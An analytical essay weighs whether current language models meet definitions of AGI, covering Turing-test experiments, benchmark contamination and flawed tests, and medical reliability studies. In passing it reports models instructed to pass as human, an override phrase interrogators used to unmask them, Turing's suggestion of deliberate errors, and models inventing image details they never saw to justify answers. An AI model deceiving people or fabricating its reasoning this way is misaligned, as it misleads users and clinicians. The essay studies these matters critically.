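In his main argument, Marcus compares AGI to a calculator. People are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, because a calculator should be right every time. He thinks an AGI should likewise do what people ask, recognize what it cannot do, and decline those tasks.

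That is a sensible standard for a tool, but it is stricter than his own definition, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's. A person who gets long multiplication wrong is unreliable at arithmetic but still has general intelligence. Marcus is answering two questions at once, whether a machine is as intelligent as a person and whether people can depend on it as they do on other machines. The second question may matter more to a hospital or a bank, but the essay is about the first.

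His examples of what AI could not do in 2023 included handling unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film, summarizing a text without making things up, and learning the rules of a game from a short explanation. Ordinary people do all of these, so a machine that failed at them also failed by Legg's definition, without any higher bar.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the third work that the rebuttal cites, is the only one with a pass mark. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. It divides general intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points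 to count as an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

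Both models scored zero on memory storage because neither could keep new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story or a user's standing preferences. Their low retrieval scores include a penalty for hallucination.

Marcus signed this paper four months before the rebuttal appeared, and it supports his conclusion, since GPT-5 scored far below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave economic usefulness out of the definition, as the rebuttal does. They agree with the essay on two other points. They exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors", and they deliberately compare the machine with an individual, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

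The rebuttal is partly right that the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues reaffirms the importance of generalization "beyond curated benchmarks". Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition is broader than any fixed dataset, and they accept many results only "subject to memorization and robustness checks". But they often use a benchmark score as the pass mark. More than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, earns both points for arithmetic, and 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a logic benchmark, earns both points for deduction. Legg and Hutter thought this kind of battery of human tests inadequate for machines in 2007. The two papers therefore take opposing positions on how to measure a machine's intelligence, although the rebuttal presents them as stages of one stable tradition.

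Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the score's equal weights, since a system with no long-term memory can still gain points for speed. He doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to an average in which strong domains compensate for weak ones. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 out of 100, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

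Hardly any human would score 100, even though each ability on the list may be common among educated adults. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile on a pattern-finding test, and full marks for mathematics require multivariate calculus. A blind person would lose at least 16 points: ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the induction puzzles that appear as pictures. If AGI requires a score of 100, Chen and colleagues can fairly reply that the paper holds machines to a standard that most generally intelligent people would fail.

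The equal weights have a good reason behind them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reasoning tests strongly predict a person's other results but need not predict an AI system's, so they give reasoning no extra weight.

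The correlation between abilities in people also helps explain why they can credit one another with general intelligence on such weak evidence. If a stranger explains a legal contract clearly, the stranger can very probably also remember a conversation from last week. The same inference would have been wrong about GPT-5 in 2025. So a machine may have to show more of its abilities directly than a person would, even if the standard for general intelligence is the same for both.

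Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only the same two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, also had to rely on the original table. The score of 57 is therefore evidence about a model from 2025 and does not show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

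### Is the economic definition weaker?

OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in the blog post *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count definitions based on paid work among those that weaken the term.

Such definitions do change the subject, but OpenAI's does not seem to lower the bar. It requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no individual does. A good tax accountant usually cannot also design a bridge or diagnose a rash. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast "human-level AI" with "economy-level AI". OpenAI's definition also includes autonomy, which the rebuttal calls for and the essay does not require. The definition is easier to meet only in that it does not require abilities nobody pays for.

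Legg thinks current models do not meet it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the world had entered the AGI era. Legg replied in a Financial Times interview that Astra could do some impressive things but, in his view, fell short of OpenAI's own definition, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

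### Which human should the machine match?

The definitions look alike because nearly all of them mention human abilities, but they do not have the same human in mind.

| Definition | Whom the machine has to match | In what |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nobody | Reward across all computable environments |
| Marcus, 2022 | Human intelligence | Flexibility, generality, resourcefulness and reliability |
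| Legg, 2023 | A typical person (and do better) | Virtually all cognitive tasks people typically do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | A human | Almost all cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI | People at work (and do better) | Most economically valuable work |

These definitions never amounted to one agreed standard that someone could later lower. Legg's own definition changed from a formula that made no reference to humans to a comparison with the typical person. Chen and colleagues' wording is close to what Legg wrote in 2023, so they did not invent a weaker definition for the occasion. The rebuttal would be easier to defend if it said that they accept weaker evidence than the definition calls for, since olympiad medals and a Turing test cover only a small part of "almost all cognitive tasks".

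Some definitions have also become stricter. In April 2025, Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The change from "most" to "all" raises the bar considerably, which counts against the rebuttal's suggestion that commercial pressure always loosens the definition.

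In 2023, other people at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that replaces a single bar with several levels, based on comparison with skilled adults. According to the blog Zbigatron, a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th and a "Virtuoso AGI" the 99th. The framework put ChatGPT at a lower level, "Emerging AGI". The term "AGI" was therefore already applied to LLMs more than two years before the essay, though the qualifier "Emerging" made the claim much less dramatic.

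"As good as an individual human" is a lower bar than perfect reliability or genius, but it is still quite demanding because ordinary people have few gaps in their abilities. Almost any adult can remember yesterday's conversation, follow the plot of a film and learn a card game from a friend. A model that proves theorems but cannot do one of these things is above the human level in one area and below it in another, so its ability can't be described by a single level. Marcus is right that beating untrained people on many tests is not enough, but meeting Legg's 2023 definition, which covers "virtually all" tasks, would take far more than that.

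### Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts

Legg has since divided AGI into two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Minimal AGI is a slightly easier target than the one Marcus objected to in 2023, because a system no longer has to be better than a typical person at the typical tasks.

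In September 2026 Legg repeated his 50% estimate and, as Constantin reports, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher bar, and said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Chen and colleagues would object that almost no human has the ability this tests for. That objection is fair if AGI means matching a person, but Hassabis takes it to mean matching everything people have shown the human brain can do.

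Legg is harder for the four to dismiss in this way. His minimal AGI is close to their own definition, and he is more optimistic about AI than the rebuttal is. Yet seven months after the essay, he still gave only even odds that minimal AGI would exist by 2028. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which he wrote with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though those gaps should close soon. Legg and the four can therefore define AGI in nearly the same words and still disagree about whether it exists, depending on how many of those failures they think the word "almost" allows.

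## What does passing the Turing test show?

Chen and colleagues put the Turing test at the bottom of their tiers of evidence, as evidence of basic literacy and adequate conversation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues still single it out as a benchmark that a system can pass by exploiting "superficial conversational cues" and gullible judges, as they think a chatbot named Eugene Goostman did in 2014. Chen and colleagues rely on a much more recent experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

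### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He reasoned that answering it directly would require finding out how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", which would turn the question into an opinion poll. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the first version of the test, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the version that later became standard, the hidden players are a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to pick out the person.

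The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imaginary player takes thirty seconds to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100. Later in the paper, he says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

Turing thought that winning the game would count for a lot but that losing would prove little, since a machine might lose because it thinks differently from a person. He compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why "a winter's day" would not do in place of "a summer's day", and then objects that Christmas is a winter's day. Turing also argued that nobody can check directly that other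 people think, so everyone follows a "polite convention" that they do. Chen and colleagues' demand for equal treatment comes from this argument.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalized version of the game, points out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. The organizers of the Goostman contest treated it as a pass mark.

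### The experiment behind the 73%

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat by text with two "witnesses" at once, a person and an AI system. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator they were human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to choose which one was. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen did this work as cognitive scientists at UC San Diego and first reported the result in March 2025, eleven months before the essay appeared. Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay.

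Many earlier tests had only two parties: a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Who are you?* reports that in one such test, with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players who faced a bot recognized it 60% of the time. A judge in a two-party test can go wrong by calling everyone human. The machine's task is usually harder when the judge can compare it with a real person, and in earlier three-party tests interrogators spotted older LLMs more than 90% of the time.

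The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

The LLMs played under one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it worked best of the five they had tried beforehand. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly repeats the user's words with the pronouns swapped and adds stock phrases.

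The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

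Every game had one person and one machine, so an interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. A rate that far above 50% means that they usually mistook the machine for the person, rather than being merely unsure which was which.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human nearly three times out of four. In a strict sense, this made it distinguishable from people, since reversing every verdict would have identified the human that often. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed. They think interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of a person and of an AI, and that a machine can fit the idea of a person better than a real student does. They suggest the human witnesses might have done just as well if they had been told to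 play an introverted 19-year-old.

### What the interrogators responded to

A Turing test score does not measure general ability. GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% without the persona, and since the network was the same, its knowledge can't explain the difference. GPT-4o on the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can translate a letter or write a program and ELIZA can do neither. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

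The conversations explain much of this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One of the reasons most often associated with correct verdicts was that a witness did *not* know something.

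In the oral exam Turing imagined in 1950, a hard question could both expose the machine and measure its intelligence. Machines now often answer hard questions better than people do, so these questions can still measure ability, but a good answer no longer suggests that the speaker is human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out how to do so. In this experiment people worked it out for them, which fits the rebuttal's objection that LLMs depend on human help.

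Jones and Bergen dispute that superficial tricks explain the result. They argue that a machine's style can make it lose but is not enough to make it win, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This is only partly convincing, since style may well decide between two witnesses who both chat sensibly. But a program needs considerable command of language to chat sensibly about whatever a stranger brings up, and ELIZA, which lacks it, lost about three-quarters of its games.

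### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, five chatbots competed before 30 judges at the Royal Society in London. The organizers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that one of the chatbots, Eugene Goostman, was the first program ever to pass the Turing test. It played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

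Goostman fooled 33% of the judges (ten out of 30, according to Communications of the ACM). The organizers had set the pass mark at 30%, the error rate implied by Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right 70% of the time.

The win impressed few people who knew the field. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described asking an online version of the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and two questions later it gave the same answer for an ant. Another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber, wrote in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that the program was using ELIZA's old tricks. He argued that a program truly passes only if judges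 do no better than chance, and these judges had been right almost 70% of the time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a $20,000 charity bet that a program would pass the test by 2029, and when people wrote to congratulate him, he called the congratulations premature. Veselov called the win "a remarkable achievement" in the organizers' announcement, but in a comment that Aaronson quoted two days later, he said, "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise."

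### How alike are the two cases?

The conditions were much the same in both experiments. Each judge had five minutes to divide between two partners. One of the 2014 judges estimated that this allowed four or five exchanges with each, about as many as Jones and Bergen's interrogators had. Neither experiment relied on specialist judges. Both machines also posed as young people, from whom judges may accept short answers and gaps in knowledge. If these are reasons to dismiss the 2014 contest, they are also reasons for some doubt about the 73%.

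Goostman's 33% is well short of the 50% that guessing would produce and not far above ELIZA's 27% with the Prolific group. The two programs' figures may not be strictly comparable, because it is unclear whether a judge in 2014 could call both partners human, and 30 judges is a small number. Still, Goostman failed by the standard that Jones and Bergen applied. Its case shows that organizers can set the pass mark too low, but not that a weak program can pass when the scoring is sound, as the rebuttal's argument requires.

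Marcus's *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* makes a broader complaint, calling the test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged ELIZA to be human in 23% of games, which gives him some support. But gullibility can't be the whole explanation. An interrogator who believed every witness would have no reason to prefer either one, and so would choose any system over the human about 50% of the time, whereas these interrogators correctly rejected ELIZA in 77% of games.

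Goostman could do nothing outside the game, and a question about a camel was enough to expose it. The LLMs that Chen and colleagues have in mind also solve olympiad problems and write working programs. The contest was the only evidence for Goostman's intelligence, whereas Chen and colleagues cite the Turing test as one piece of evidence among many. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that passing the test does not establish general intelligence, but the essay doesn't claim that it does.

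The essay's argument barely depends on the 73%. GPT-4.5 could presumably hold an adequate conversation even in the games it lost, and anyone who has used a chatbot can check that without a Turing test. The number is fair evidence that the model can converse adequately, which hardly anyone disputes, though it sounds like strong evidence for a bolder claim.

### Longer games, other languages and speech

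Four exchanges are not many, so Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment with 15-minute games. They published it in May 2026, after both the essay and the rebuttal. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 people recruited through Prolific, the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

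Both LLMs passed again, so the first result was not just due to the short time limit. The extra time may have helped the interrogators slightly, since LLaMa fell to 56% from the 65% it had reached with the Prolific group in the five-minute games, but that drop is small enough to be chance. The longer games also don't show how the LLMs would do in an hour.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study from September, tested whether a pass in English carries over to a smaller language. Its researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges reached 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three, which met the criterion for a pass that the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, however, judges able to spot the machine 60% of the time might easily have produced the same result.

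Machines have done less well in other formats. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed participants group discussions, some real and some written entirely by an LLM, and they identified the human ones 61% of the time. Participants could read the discussions but not ask questions. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time. This figure is the judges' success rate, unlike GPT-4.5's 73%, which was the machine's.

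None of this answers the rebuttal's point about "non-expert evaluators". Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew a lot about LLMs, or used chatbots often, were no better at identifying the human. But the most successful interrogators typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and an expert would probably try both early on. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, cash incentives, practice with feedback and games of an hour or more as future work.

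Soon after the Goostman contest, Marcus suggested replacing Turing's game with what he called in Scientific American "a more robust comprehension challenge". A machine would watch a television program it had never seen and answer questions about it, a task in which skill with slang would not help much.

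## Do high benchmark scores carry over to unfamiliar and real situations?

The objection to the Turing test is part of a broader complaint in the rebuttal by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who think the essay confuses high benchmark scores with the flexibility to cope with real situations. They claim that scores, even across many tasks, are not enough to establish general intelligence. They also claim that current systems don't have it, because flexibility, generality and reliability "remain elusive" in the real-world evidence.

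The second claim, that LLMs lack flexibility, doesn't follow from the first. If a driving examiner takes bribes, a pass from that examiner is worthless as evidence, but the person who got it may still drive well. To support the second claim, the three need evidence of LLMs failing in unfamiliar situations. They rely mainly on one study of medical questions, along with some economic evidence.

### How a score can mislead

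A benchmark tests a skill outside the setting where people use it. A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts and a few possible answers, while a real patient may leave out the most important symptom. The exam is useful if people who do well on it also tend to do well with patients, but that link may not hold for a machine even if it holds for human doctors. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its makers intend.

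When benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. "Teaching to the test" can also inflate scores without any leak, and according to the rebuttal it has become more common as more money depends on the scores. For example, if a benchmark consists of puzzles about train timetables, a developer can generate a million similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model's score goes up, though it may be no better at planning a trip.

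*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once people optimize for it. Optimizing for a test does less harm when the test covers more of what it is meant to measure. Medical students, for example, can practice on old exam papers without much harm because the papers cover much of what they need to know.

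Developers also choose which scores to advertise. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one announcement, so readers often had no way to compare two models. The researchers looked only at announcements, not at more technical documents, where developers may report more.

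Their findings about which subjects the benchmarks cover are a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks at least partly tested mathematics. The makers of the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning claimed to measure these abilities in general, but their questions were mostly about science, engineering and especially mathematics. The essay's own evidence of expert ability is also weighted toward these subjects, although its definition requires breadth.

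### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a benchmark becoming unreliable comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model gets a bug report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the bug. It writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they found defective. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

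On 23 February 2026, six days after the longer version of the rebuttal appeared, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), explaining why it no longer reported the score. The record had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

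The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. For example, one original fix addressed three bugs, but the description given to the model mentioned only one of them and the tests covered all three.

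OpenAI also found contamination, which it first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these required a setting that the description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, trying different approaches to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification code.

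These two faults push the score in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that. A model that remembered the fixes could score higher without being any better at programming, while a model that didn't remember them would lose points for correct work. The rebuttal mentions only contamination, but it has strong support on that point because the company that made the benchmark has admitted the problem. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

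OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for now. The same kind of questioning revealed some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

A cleaner benchmark can still leave out much of the job. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 but 29.3% on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, would accept the model's code. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria. Under the method described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change must pass hidden tests, leave the rest of the program working, and follow the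 project's conventions.

The two scores use different scales, so the 51-point gap doesn't measure how much ability is lost outside the test. It does show how much the scores depend on what counts as success. Code that works may still be hard for the next programmer to understand, and a test that only runs the code won't detect this.

Cognition made the benchmark harder in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the maintainers' own solutions now change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the others get partial credit based on the weight of the criteria they meet. Cognition thinks models still struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee a change's long-term effects. These abilities are reasonable examples of what the rebuttal means by flexibility.

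Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, 49.1%, in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean maintainers would accept 49.1% of the model's changes. Anthropic also lists work the model did outside any benchmark, such as designing three working electronic devices from scratch. These examples are closer to real use than a score is, but Anthropic picked them, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds.

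Cognition also published scores for six models on both versions of FrontierCode.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

On the older version, all six models score within eight points of each other. On the newer one, the spread is nearly 22 points, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, and the company led with its version 1.1 score when launching it in September. Cognition may have tuned the model to its own test, perhaps without meaning to, or bigger tasks may need something the two leading models have more of. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

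The same thing happened with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models, which all scored between 81.5% and 92.8% on version 2.1 but between 7.6% and 57.9% on version 4. SWE-2 had the highest score on version 2.1, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but its 27.3% on version 4 was less than half of Astra's score.

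A high score on a programming test can be a poor guide even to performance on the next edition of the same test, which supports the claim that scores are insufficient evidence. But the best models' scores fell much less than the others' when FrontierCode changed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write about how "current AI systems" behave outside the tests, and these results suggest that this behavior depends a good deal on the system.

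### Medical questions with the pictures removed

In their rebuttal, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models trained for benchmarks perform worse in real-world settings that differ only modestly from the test. Their main evidence is a medical study from Microsoft Research, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six models medical questions: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Each question came with a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and a list of possible answers. The researchers then altered the questions in several ways and compared the scores.

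The questions came from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. For some tests, Gu and colleagues used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The table shows GPT-5's results.

| Change to the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picture removed, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
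| Picture removed, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Picture removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, picture kept | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, picture removed | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, picture kept | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, picture removed | 37.7% | 20.0% |
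| Picture swapped so that a different option is correct, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The most suspicious result is that GPT-5 answered 37.7% of these questions correctly without the picture it needed to answer them. It may have memorized some of the questions, since many are online. It may also have used clues in the answer options, because exam writers usually pick wrong answers that resemble the right one. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the original wrong answers with irrelevant ones, GPT-5 without the picture did exactly as well as guessing, which fits both explanations.

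However, the researchers had told the models to reply only with one of the options, and a student given that instruction would guess too. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without the picture and got the lowest score, 3.4%, but Gu and colleagues think its refusals may reflect more appropriate caution. When they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest answer without the picture, four of the five models they tested this way did slightly better without the picture. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

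Quattrociocchi and colleagues summarize the study as finding that models remain accurate without key inputs but become unstable under minor shifts. The first claim is too strong for the questions that matter most, which are those that can't be answered without the picture. GPT-5 lost nearly half its score on those questions when the picture was removed. It kept most of its score on the JAMA questions, but clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that people could answer many of those from the text alone, so answering them without the picture is not evidence of a trick.

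The second half depends on which change one looks at. Gu and colleagues say in their abstract that leading systems change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. But when they reordered the options and kept the picture, as in a normal exam, only o4-mini did worse, by six questions out of 175. The scores of the other four stayed about the same or rose slightly. (A steady score could still hide individual answers that changed in both directions.)

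The swapped pictures are much better evidence for the rebuttal. The question and the options stayed the same, but the new picture made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5% and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. A model that answered by reading the first picture should usually be able to read the second. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder or less clear, and there were only 40 questions, but these problems are unlikely to explain falls of more than 30 points.

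They also read the explanations that models gave for their answers. Some models chose the right option without seeing the picture, then described details of it when asked for their reasons. This is a serious failing in a medical adviser, because a doctor reading the explanation would take it as evidence that the model had seen the picture.

The study by Gu and colleagues used benchmark tests and involved no patients, so it can't show directly that models do worse in real-world settings. The task closest to hospital work was writing reports on chest X-rays. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on this task than the older GPT-4o on a combined measure of quality (0.628 against 0.670), while MedVersa, a specialized medical system, scored 1.103. None of the models is current in December 2026, and the study found that newer models did better than older ones even on the altered questions.

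### When members of the public ask the questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Nature Medicine published their experiment on 9 February, a week after the essay. The rebuttal doesn't cite it, although it would have been better evidence than Gu and colleagues' study.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday cases, including pneumonia, gallstones and a type of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms. The participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted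 website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

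Much of the information got lost in the conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. They suggested 2.21 conditions on average. About a third of these were right, and people were not good at telling which ones. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

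Benchmark scores did little to predict this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it were right less than 20% of the time. Having a chatbot play the patient didn't help much with prediction either. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were weakly related or unrelated to the human results.

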